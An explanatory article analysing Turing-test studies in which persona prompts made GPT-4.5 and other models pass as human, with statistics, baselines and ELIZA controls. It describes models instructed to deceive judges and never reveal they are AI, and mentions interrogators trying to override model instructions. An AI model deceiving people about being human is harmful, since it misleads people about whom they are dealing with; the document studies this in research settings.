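# Persona prompts and perceived humanness in language models, and what they mean for evaluation

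## Persona prompts and the ways humanness is measured

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model to speak as a particular character. Judges questioned OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person side by side, then picked which one they thought was human. They picked the model in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt and in 36% when it did not.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported both figures from a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a version with conversations three times as long. Both conditions used the same model and differed in a passage of fewer than 200 words at the start of its prompt.

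### System prompts and the default assistant character

A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, it learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. Its developers then train it further, partly with feedback on its answers, until it responds to questions as an assistant would. When a company offers such a model in a chat window, software assembles a text for each reply, and the model continues it. The text starts with the system prompt, a passage that the company or its customer wrote in advance and that users usually do not see. The conversation so far follows, with labels for who wrote each message. In the Turing tests, the software updated part of the system prompt before every message so that the model always had the current time and the minutes left in the game.

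A chat model with no instructions about how to sound still has a recognisable manner. It tends to write complete, well-punctuated sentences in an even tone, offer help, and say that it is an AI if asked. This default assistant character comes from the training that follows pretraining. It suits most of the work people give these models, but in a Turing test it reveals that the speaker is a machine.

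A system prompt can contain a goal, a character, a writing style and facts about the situation, and it helps to keep these apart because experiments often change several at once. Jones and Bergen's prompts contain all four, mostly in labelled blocks. The goal was to convince the interrogator that the model was human. Under "Personality" they described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and does not know much about the world. Under "Linguistic Style" they ruled out full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, asked for replies mostly under five words long, and allowed slang such as "ngl" in moderation. The facts included recent news, the top of the music charts, a name, a city, the local time and the $13.75 that participants in one study earned.

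The replies below are invented to show how the answer to "what did you do today" might change as a deployer adds the ingredients one at a time.

| The system prompt contains | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | I'm an AI, so I don't have days the way you do, but I'd love to hear about yours! |
| A goal: convince the judge that you are human | It was a lovely day, thanks for asking! I caught up on some work and then went for a walk. How was yours? |
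| The goal and a character: a shy 19-year-old who plays video games | Not a lot, to be honest. I stayed in and played video games for most of the afternoon. |
| The goal, the character and a style: very short, lower case, no full stops | not much just played games |
| All of these and a fact: you are taking part in a paid online study | games mostly, now im doing this study |

The goal of passing as human stops the model from admitting that it is an AI, but the model still sounds like an assistant. The character gives it something to talk about, the style changes the surface of its writing, and the facts keep it from failing questions any participant could answer. The experiment put character and style in the same persona prompt, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap between 36% and 73%. The persona prompt also weakened the goal slightly by describing someone who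 doesn't try very hard to convince the other person.

### Turing's game and its two versions

Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He started from a game with no machine in it. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, questions them, and tries to tell which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to cause a wrong identification and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, so his standard was how well a human impostor does. Later in the paper he restated the game with a machine in the man's role and a man in the woman's, which is closer to the version that researchers now run.

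A different number from the same paper often serves as the pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast about the machines of around 2000, never the criterion. Using it as the pass mark matters in practice because a machine then passes if interrogators mistake it for the human 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 without a character, at 36%, would have passed.

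Current experiments call the judge the interrogator and the people or machines being questioned the witnesses. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human witness and a machine witness at once and has to say which is the human. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. The pass rate is the share of a witness's games in which the interrogator judges it to be human. Comparing the rate with 50% is straightforward only in the three-party test.

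In this test, the interrogator must choose which of two witnesses is human, so random guessing would give the machine and the human each a 50% win rate. The two rates add up to 100%, so if the machine wins 36% of games, the humans win 64%.

In a two-party test, a machine's pass rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for real people under the same judges, because the two rates can vary independently. An interrogator who calls everyone human gives every witness a pass rate of 100%, and a suspicious one may fail real people as often as programs. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a contest in the form of a Turing test, each of the two human participants seemed like a machine to at least one judge. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed in 49.7% of games. Real people in the same test passed in 66%, so judges did favour them, although the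 model's rate alone could suggest that judges were guessing. If a judge met people and the model equally often, these rates would make the judge right about 58% of the time, the average of 66% (people correctly called human) and 50.3% (the model correctly called a machine).

Jones and Bergen consider the three-party test harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of a remembered idea of one. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so cannot pass or fail both. They argue that the test supports a stronger conclusion as well, because a machine that reaches 50% is indistinguishable from a human to those interrogators, whereas one that does well in a two-party test may just be easy to mistake for a human.

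That conclusion holds at 50% but makes less sense well above it. Interrogators who pick the machine as the human in 73% of games are responding to some difference between the two witnesses but misinterpreting it. According to Jones and Bergen, a verdict reflects how well a witness fits the interrogator's ideas of how people and AI systems write. A machine can fit the interrogator's idea of human writing better than an actual person does. A Turing test therefore measures perceived humanness, the degree to which judges take a speaker to be human. A high score doesn't show how much the speaker resembles a human in other respects.

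Some studies use other scales. The Finnish Turing test in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) let judges remain undecided and used an identification ratio on which 0 is chance. Its figures fit the formula (right − wrong) / all verdicts, with 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided giving 0.03. The model met the preregistered passing criterion, but 36 games provide only weak evidence of indistinguishability. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.3, so judges may have had a real advantage.

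Humanness can also be measured with language models instead of people as judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models sort 557 pairs of finished conversations from the three-party experiment into human and machine. The models see only questions that someone else chose to ask, so their accuracy is not a substitute for an interrogator's.

### ELIZA and the use of a weak opponent

Any 50% result could also mean that the judges weren't paying attention, because random clicking produces 50% too. To test for this, experimenters use a manipulation check: they include a witness so weak that attentive judges should recognize it as a machine. They usually choose ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s.

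*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that holds a typed conversation without understanding its subject. The program scans the user's sentence for ranked keywords and applies a template attached to the one it selects. For "It seems that you hate me", the template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". A rule paired with the template keeps "hate", swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase in front, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an empty remark or reuses something from earlier in the conversation.

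The templates are in a script, separate from the program, and anyone could write a new one. The best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist understood and has a reason for asking.

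ELIZA's scripts are early relatives of the persona prompt. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of getting the original code running again, describes scripts as containing the language rules that determine ELIZA's personality, and a new script would have given the same program a different personality. But ELIZA's script holds every pattern the program can use, while a persona prompt describes a character in a few sentences and leaves the model to produce the replies. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not a conversational companion.

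Users treated ELIZA as a companion. Weizenbaum wrote in a 1976 book that very short exposure to a simple program had induced delusional thinking in quite normal people. This tendency to read understanding or feeling into a simple program's output is called the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen describe it as the basis of the primary objection to the Turing test as a measure of intelligence, since people who are prone to it may be poor judges of intelligent behaviour.

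In the three-party tests, ELIZA won 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the fifteen-minute ones, both well below chance, so the interrogators could pick out a human when the alternative was poor enough. Not all of ELIZA's wins were due to gullibility. Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators had chosen it because it did not behave like an AI; one doubted that an AI would be so rude. The comparison with ELIZA shows that judges notice a large difference, such as the one between a person and a 1960s program, but it cannot show that they would notice a small one.

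### What a baseline can be

To say that a persona prompt raises a score, one needs a score without it, and "without" has at least three meanings.

The first condition is no system prompt, which leaves the default assistant character in place. Jones and Bergen write that such a model would fail a Turing test for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. Their main experiments did not include this condition, so the claim rests on how chat models are known to behave.

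Another possible baseline is the system prompt that a company uses by default in its own chat product. It is the right comparison for studying what ordinary users encounter. However, it is hard to reproduce, because the company can revise the prompt at any time and researchers who use the model through an API generally don't get the same one.

Most published comparisons use a baseline prompt that gives the model a goal but no character. The no-persona baseline behind the 36% is of this kind. Jones and Bergen told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game, the news, the name and city, and the time. The text shared by both conditions also told the model to keep most messages under 30 characters, avoid special formatting and never suggest that it was an AI. The comparison therefore isolates what a character and a detailed style add for a model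 that already has a goal, a cover story and an instruction not to reveal that it is an AI. The gap between a persona-prompted model and an unprompted one is probably larger.

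## The three-party Turing tests with and without a persona prompt

Jones and Bergen posted the first version of their study in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the longer version in May 2026. The published article covers three experiments. Two used games of up to five minutes, one with students and one with paid online workers, and compared models given the persona prompt with models given the no-persona baseline. The third used fifteen-minute games and gave every language model the persona prompt. The researchers preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before they had results, so they could not decide afterwards which comparison mattered most.

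### Recruitment and the course of a game

The first participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, aged 21 on average, who received course credit. After analysing those games, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 158 people, aged 39 on average, from Prolific, a website through which researchers pay people to take part in studies. The two experiments were identical apart from a few facts in the prompts. Students on one campus know the same courses, slang and places to eat, which an interrogator can ask about, so running both groups shows whether the result depends on how much the players have in common.

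Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. Before each round, participants waited in an online lobby until the software paired them. One became the interrogator and the other the human witness, and the software then picked a machine witness. The interrogator knew that one witness was a person and the other an AI, and saw the two conversations side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app. The interrogator wrote first in both conversations. After that, players could send only one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters. Neither witness could see the other's conversation.

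Language models produce text faster than people type, so an instant reply would have exposed the machine. The software therefore delayed each machine reply by a short time that depended on the lengths of the reply and the message it answered.

A game ended after five minutes, or sooner if the interrogator was ready to decide. The interrogator then picked the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. The median game took 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so a typical interrogator had only about four replies from each witness to go on. Interrogators did not find out after a round whether they had been right, so they could not use their mistakes to improve. In the public version of the game that UC San Diego hosts, players find out who the witnesses were at the end of each game.

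The researchers sorted the machine witnesses into four groups, and each interrogator met one machine from every group:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt
- LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, with the persona prompt
- either of those two models with the no-persona baseline
- either ELIZA or OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.5, with the no-persona baseline

The same people judged models with and without the persona prompt, so a difference in skill between two sets of interrogators cannot explain the gap. But the persona versions played about twice as many games as any other witness, because they did not share a group. GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona prompt is based on 254 games and its 36% without it on 141, so the lower figure is less precise.

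After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. They report 445 undergraduate games in their methods section, but the games in their results table add up to 447, a mismatch too small to affect any conclusion.

### The two prompts

The table sets the two prompts side by side, with the details that differed between the student and Prolific versions.

| Part of the prompt | No-persona baseline | Persona prompt |
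|---|---|---|
| Goal | Convince the interrogator that you are human | The same, but the character isn't trying very hard |
| Rules | The instructions that human players received and a description of the interface | The same |
| News | Events from after the model's training data ended | The same |
| Shared knowledge | A name, a city and the time; the payment (Prolific) or current psychology courses (undergraduates) | The same |
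| Basic conduct | Most messages under 30 characters, no special formatting, never suggest that you are an AI | The same |
| Character | None | A nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and knows little about the world |
| Style | Nothing further | Replies mostly under five words, no full stops at the ends of sentences, no apostrophes in contractions, some slang |

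Jones and Bergen call the baseline instructions "very minimal", which is fair because they give little guidance on manner. As the table shows, the baseline models still had explicit instructions, but no description of whom to imitate. UC San Diego's news office inaccurately writes in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) that the models did far worse "without explicit instructions".

Some press coverage has also misreported the persona prompt. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* prints an excerpt about a blunt, "laconic" typist whose spelling "isn't great" because of haste, and attributes the model's success to typos and bad maths. The excerpt does not match the persona prompt published for the Prolific experiment, so anyone who repeated the test with it would be testing a different character.

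Jones and Bergen also selected the persona prompt for its performance. Before the main experiments, they tested five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and kept the prompt and the two models that did best.

### Win rates in the two groups

The table shows how many games each machine witness won and the results of the significance tests. The totals for both groups are sums of the counts, and they differ slightly from the article's overall rates of 36% for GPT-4.5 without a persona and 21% for GPT-4o.

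| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups | Compared with 50% | Compared with ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) | Above in both groups | Higher in both groups |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) | No clear difference with undergraduates; above with Prolific workers | Higher in both groups |
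| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) | Below with undergraduates; no clear difference with Prolific workers | Higher with Prolific workers only |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) | Below with undergraduates; no clear difference with Prolific workers | No clear difference in either group |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) | Below in both groups | |
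| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) | Below in both groups | No clear difference in either group |

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats every game as independent gives a 95% interval of about 28 to 47 points, so the prompt clearly had an effect, though its exact size is uncertain. The prompt also raised LLaMa-3.1-405B's win rate by 18 points, with an interval of about 7 to 29. Jones and Bergen found that models did better overall with the persona prompt than without it, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

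The persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 about twice as much as it helped LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4.5 scored 35.5% with the baseline prompt, slightly below LLaMa's 38.2%, but led by more than 16 points with the persona prompt. A researcher who had run only the baseline would have concluded that the models were about equally good at passing as human.

Every machine witness did worse with the undergraduates than with the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge of their campus and its slang, even though the prompts for that experiment included the current course offerings. GPT-4.5's win rate with the persona prompt fell the least, by about 6 points, while LLaMa's fell by about 20 with either prompt. The character's age does not seem to explain GPT-4.5's success. A 19-year-old would fit in with the undergraduates and be unusually young among the Prolific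 workers, whose average age was 39, yet the character won more often with the Prolific workers. This is weak evidence because the groups differ in other ways too.

Jones and Bergen call it striking that, without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. That is a fair description of GPT-4o, whose win rate was slightly below ELIZA's. For GPT-4.5, the lack of a significant difference partly reflects the small number of games. Its win rate was 15 points above ELIZA's among Prolific workers and 9 points above among undergraduates, and when the two groups are pooled, chance would produce the difference only about 3% of the time. GPT-4.5 without a persona was probably a little more convincing than ELIZA, though it still lost nearly two games in three.

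### Why a null result can count as a pass

A machine passes the three-party test if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A significance test can reject the hypothesis that interrogators were guessing, but failing to reject it does not show that they were guessing. With few enough games, even a poor impostor's win rate will not be significantly below 50%.

Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42.1% of 76 games. This was not significantly different from 50% at the conventional 0.05 threshold (P = 0.09), so the model passed in that group by the rule that Jones and Bergen applied to the persona versions. If it had won the same share of 147 games, the number that the persona version played, P would have been about 0.03 and the model would have failed. LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona also passed with Prolific workers but failed with undergraduates. Jones and Bergen say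 that the models did not "robustly" pass without the persona prompt, which is more accurate than saying that they failed.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem and offer the ELIZA check as one answer. They also test a stronger hypothesis, that the machine wins significantly more than half of its games. A small sample then makes it harder for the machine to succeed, because success requires positive evidence. They know of nobody who has proposed this as a requirement for passing, but it avoids relying on a null result.

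GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt met the stronger standard in both groups. The article reports z-scores, which measure the distance from 50% in standard errors, of 3.86 for undergraduates and 5.87 for Prolific workers. Values above about 2 are conventionally significant, so the claim that GPT-4.5 passed doesn't rest on a failure to find a difference.

Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that a machine with a 73% win rate is distinguishable from people. They argue that people would also differ from one another if they competed as witnesses, since some fit an interrogator's expectations better than others. On this view, a machine can be more convincing than most people, just as one person can be more convincing than another, and its win rate could fall if people changed their ideas of how an AI writes.

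The evidence that LLaMa-3.1-405B passed with the persona prompt is weaker and varies by group. UC San Diego describes its overall win rate of 56% as statistically indistinguishable from that of the humans it competed with. Among Prolific workers, it won 65% of games, significantly more than half (z = 3.42), so those interrogators tended to choose wrongly. Among undergraduates, it won 45%, and only in this group does the pass depend entirely on finding no significant difference from chance. The 95% confidence interval there is roughly 36% to 55%, so the undergraduates may have correctly identified the human as often as 64% of the time.

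An equivalence test would show more directly whether a machine's win rate is close to 50%. The researcher sets a margin in advance, for example 10 points on either side of 50%, and the machine passes only if the whole confidence interval for its win rate falls within that margin. LLaMa's result with undergraduates would fail at that margin because the interval extends below 40%. The article gives the z-score for this comparison as −0.961 in one passage and −0.193 in another. The second looks like a slip, since the counts support −0.961, but the result is not significantly different from chance with either value.

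### The fifteen-minute replication

In a three-party test, the interrogator has to divide only five minutes between two conversations. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that this gives the machine fewer exchanges with the interrogator than a two-party test would, and cites another three-party experiment with a contrasting outcome as a reason for more controlled work. Jones and Bergen consider the three-party test harder for a machine, but the shared time could make it easier by leaving the interrogator less opportunity to question each witness.

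For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific participants, aged 41 on average, and analysed 396 games. Each participant played four rounds, two in each role. Interrogators could not end a game early, so every game lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the shorter experiment. OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5 from its API, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5 ("gpt-5-chat-latest"). They gave GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B the same persona prompt and kept ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

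| Machine witness | Wins | Win rate | Compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59.3% | Marginally above (P = 0.05 after correction) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 84 of 151 | 55.6% | No clear difference (P = 0.17) |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 16.8% | Far below |

The correction accounts for the higher chance of a false positive that comes with running several tests. Both language models passed, with win rates of at least 50%. Both also did much better than ELIZA, which interrogators identified in 83% of games. The evidence that GPT-5 outperformed the human witnesses is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4.5 in the five-minute games.

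This experiment did not test models without a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen's preregistration kept their earlier hypotheses except those about such models. The replication therefore shows that people can still judge models with the persona prompt to be human in fifteen-minute conversations, but it does not show whether the gap between prompts changes as conversations get longer. Models without a persona might give themselves away more often over time, or the persona might become harder to sustain.

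The 59% for GPT-5 is also hard to compare with the 76% for GPT-4.5 among Prolific workers, because both the model and the length of the game changed. Only ELIZA and LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona prompt played Prolific workers at both lengths. In the longer games, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is clear evidence by itself, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, but together they suggest that interrogators did somewhat better in the longer games. The longer games also had different participants and took place later, so the extra time is only one possible explanation.

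In games with a five-minute limit, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games and less accurate against ELIZA, with no significant relationship between game length and accuracy overall. These results are difficult to interpret because interrogators could stop whenever they liked. Someone who recognised ELIZA at once could end the game, while someone who was unsure would carry on, so interrogators would be right more often in short games against ELIZA even if extra time did no harm. When games were fixed at fifteen minutes, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

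### Limits of the design

Since the persona prompt changed character and style together, the models may have passed the test with superficial tricks, such as using vocabulary and punctuation that interrogators don't associate with AI. Jones and Bergen accept that this may be part of the explanation, because interrogators often mentioned a witness's writing style. But they argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine competes with a real person in every game and has to seem more human than half of them.

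By that argument, the machine's manner has to beat what real people produce, but surface style alone could still be enough to do that. A person who types full sentences with correct punctuation may lose to a machine that writes three words in lower case, even if the machine has no other advantage. Settling this would require one condition with the style rules and no character, and another with the character and no style rules. None of the three experiments included either condition. Jones and Bergen say that future work should examine which features of a prompt make a model seem human.

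The human witnesses also had no equivalent of the persona prompt. They were asked to convince the interrogator that they were human, with no advice on how to do it. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people would have matched the model if they had also been told to act as an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. The 73% therefore comes from comparing a coached model with uncoached people. That is the relevant comparison for someone worried about strangers online, since people there are not usually coached either. It is less useful for judging whether the model imitates people better than people could imitate a type of person.

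GPT-4o played only with the baseline prompt, as part of the control group, so its 21% win rate is comparable only to the 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1-405B under the same prompt, a gap of about 15 points. It often appears instead beside their results with a persona prompt, as when UC San Diego lists it with 73% for GPT-4.5 and 56% for LLaMa. GPT-4o might have done far better with a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier two-party test in which judges judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time, although a two-party pass rate and a three-party win rate are not directly comparable.

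Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Wellyanto and colleagues say the Turing test results depend strongly on the prompt, and support this by comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% that GPT-4 reached with its best prompt. The two tests also differed in model and format. The conclusion is right, but the evidence for it is the two GPT-4.5 results from the same experiment, in which only the prompt changed.

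The judges were students, who received course credit, and Prolific workers, who were paid to take part. Neither group earned more for choosing correctly. Jones and Bergen tested whether age, knowledge of language models, frequency of chatbot use and other characteristics predicted accuracy, but none had a consistent effect across the two five-minute experiments. Knowledge of language models also made no significant difference in the fifteen-minute games.

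Experts might still do better. An exit survey can separate people who know a little about language models from those who know a bit more, but the experiments did not specifically recruit people who study them professionally. Jones and Bergen suggest testing specialists in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers, letting them practise with feedback, and running games of an hour or more. There are signs that some of these changes would matter. Interrogators who sent nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were right most often, though few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. If motivated or practised judges are better at spotting the machine, the win rates overstate how well the models would do against them. The gap between the two prompts might shrink or grow, depending on which version those judges found easier to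 detect.

Other researchers can no longer repeat the main comparison exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company announced GPT-4.5's retirement on 14 April 2025, about two weeks after the preprint appeared, and ended API access on 14 July. OpenAI had offered GPT-4.5 as a preview model, and it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. The version of GPT-5 from the longer experiment was available until 23 July 2026, two months after the journal article came out.

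Jones and Bergen have published their data, analysis code and full anonymised transcripts, so others can check the statistics and reread the conversations. But they cannot put new questions to GPT-4.5, try another baseline prompt on it or test the persona's character without its style. They can still do all of this with LLaMa-3.1-405B, because Meta released the model's weights. A replication with LLaMa would start from a smaller effect, though, because its gap between the two prompts was 18 points, about half of GPT-4.5's.

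## Other tests in which people judged language models

Jones and Bergen's comparison of two prompts comes from a single laboratory, which picked its persona prompt because it had done well in a trial. Other researchers need to repeat the comparison to find out whether the gap holds elsewhere. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) gave both kinds of prompt to a far smaller model and recruited 142 judges. Instructions to seem human raised the share of judges who took the model for a person by 22 to 24 percentage points.

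Most other tests with human judges kept the prompt fixed. The researchers gave every model a character, or at least told it to pass as a person, and counted how often it succeeded. Such a test shows how convincing a prompted model is to a particular group of judges, but not how much the prompt contributed, because the judges never judged the same model without it.

### Two-party tests from 2023 and 2024

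The largest of these tests was *Human or Not?*, an online game that Jannai and colleagues reported on in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played it. Each chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. The bots were language models with persona prompts. Rahimov and colleagues write that the designers gave them personalities, backstories, deliberate delays, slang and jokes. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players guessed right in 68% of all games and 60% of games against a bot, although Rahimov and colleagues put the second figure at 62%.

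Since players were right in 68% of games overall but only 60% against bots, real people must have passed as human in over 68% of their games, compared with about 40% for the bots. Rahimov and colleagues write that Jannai and colleagues counted the bots' result as passing the Turing test, but the bots fell at least 28 points short of people. The gap might have been wider if everyone had played to win, since some human players answered as they imagined a bot would.

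In Jones and Bergen's public Turing test of 2023, judges took GPT-4 for a human 49.7% of the time with the best of several prompts, compared with 66% for real people. This result depends on the researchers' search for a good prompt as well as on the model, so a team that tried fewer prompts would probably have reported a lower figure for GPT-4.

Jones and Bergen ran a more controlled version in 2024. Judges talked to one witness for five minutes and took a prompted GPT-4 for human in 54% of conversations. A Hungarian news report, 24.hu's *Karnyújtásnyira kerültek az emberi kommunikációtól a gépek* (2024), gives rates of about two thirds for real people and 22% for ELIZA. The ELIZA rate is too low for the judges to have been guessing at random. Jones and Bergen expected GPT-4 to do better in ordinary life, where people aren't looking for a machine. The researchers randomised which witness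 a judge met, but GPT-4 always had the same prompt, so the 54% is another result for a prompted model with no unprompted baseline.

In a later two-party test, again with a persona, GPT-4o was judged human 77% of the time. The rates rose from 49.7% to 54% to 77% as the models got newer, but the prompts and judges also changed between tests, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better models.

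In two other tests, by contrast, interrogators usually recognised GPT-4. Rahimov and colleagues describe a three-party test by Temtsin and colleagues (2025) with no time limit, in which interrogators recognised GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of games. They also cite Restrepo Echavarría (2025), whose interrogators chatted over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and recognised ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 sessions. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the 97% to longer conversations. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both language models in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games won more than half of them with the persona prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions might explain part of the difference, but Rahimov and colleagues don't describe them.

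### Human-like instructions for a very small model

For their own experiment, Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 405 billion in LLaMa-3.1-405B. They recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US residents with long records of approved work.

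The study used two kinds of test. In the simple one, a judge chatted for two minutes in a single window, always with the model, and then said whether the other side was human. In the enhanced one, a judge chatted for five minutes in two windows, one with the model and one with a person, and then said which was which. The person tried to help the judge. If the judge chose correctly, the judge and the person both earned a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay. A short quiz beforehand removed people who hadn't paid attention to the instructions.

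Each test had versions with and without prompt engineering. Under the published guidelines, the prompted model was to mimic "a real person with emotions, sarcasm, and quirks". It was to make occasional typos, hesitate, vary the length of its replies, use some slang and emojis, tell personal anecdotes and never admit to being an AI. The guidelines described how people in general behave and included no name, age or occupation, whereas Jones and Bergen's prompt described one particular person.

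In the simple test, the model's pass rate rose from 32% without the guidelines, when 28 of 41 judges recognised it, to 56% with them, when 18 of 41 did. In the enhanced test, its win rate rose from 7% without the guidelines, when 27 of 29 judges picked it out, to 29% with them, when 22 of 31 did.

Chance alone would produce gaps this large about three to five times in a hundred, so a real effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Rough 95% intervals run from 4 to 45 points in the simple test and from 4 to 41 in the enhanced one. The researchers also don't report randomly assigning people to the two prompts. If the people who took one version happened to be better judges, that difference would look like an effect of the prompt.

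Rahimov and colleagues' significance tests compare the simple format with the enhanced one, so they don't test the effect of the prompt. The researchers conclude from one of these tests that prompt engineering has a significant effect, but both groups of judges in that test talked to the prompted model. The published statistics also don't match the counts. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the format made no difference. Recalculating it gives about 6.2 without the guidelines and 5.2 with them, but the paper reports 4.97 and 6.21. All four values are statistically significant, so the finding about formats still holds.

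Despite these weaknesses, the experiment offers some evidence on whether the persona effect persists when judges have a reason to concentrate, a question Jones and Bergen left open. Judges in the enhanced test had a bonus, more time and a human partner working with them. The gap between prompts was still 22 points, compared with 24 in the simple test.

The format mattered about as much as the prompt. Without the guidelines, judges were 25 points more accurate in the enhanced test than in the simple one, and with them, 27 points more accurate. Rahimov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two windows, but the length, the bonus, the quiz and the helpful partner also changed. A prompt can make a large difference without producing a pass. In the enhanced test, the model won only 29% of games even with the guidelines, which is significantly below half.

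A lenient pass mark would have hidden the effect in the simple test. Rahimov and colleagues say that researchers often let a machine pass if judges recognise it no more than 66.7% to 70% of the time. Without the guidelines, the billion-parameter model had no instructions to seem human, and judges recognised it 68% of the time. It would therefore pass at the 70% threshold and fail at 66.7%.

### Finished answers and live questions

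In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues covered a much wider range of tasks. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges. In most tests, the judge saw a finished answer, such as a caption for a photograph, and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers came from people.

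The researchers summarise each task with a number they call imitation detectability. It is the average of the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers that they called machine. A value of 0.5 means judges couldn't tell the two apart, and 1 means they always could. The table shows the results for human judges, averaged over the models in each task. The values for the three vision tasks are calculated from the published shares.

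| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged human | Imitation detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Naming an associated word | 58% | 53% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.58 |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 37% | 0.58 |
| Predicting eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

In the conversation task, judges read transcripts of up to 24 messages and labelled each speaker. They labelled machines as human 53% of the time and people as human 66% of the time. These rates are almost the same as those for GPT-4 and people in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, although several of the machines were much weaker than GPT-4, including versions of GPT-3 and Blenderbot, an earlier chatbot from Meta. The judges couldn't ask questions that would expose a machine, and the people in the conversations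 weren't trying to expose one.

The models in this task had instructions, but not a persona in Jones and Bergen's sense. For GPT-3, the researchers wrote a short scene in which two friends with random names greet each other, talk about a topic such as films, give long answers and often disagree. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA 3.3, software cut each reply to a length drawn from real human messages, which had some of the same effect as a style rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these set-ups with versions that lacked the scene or the cuts.

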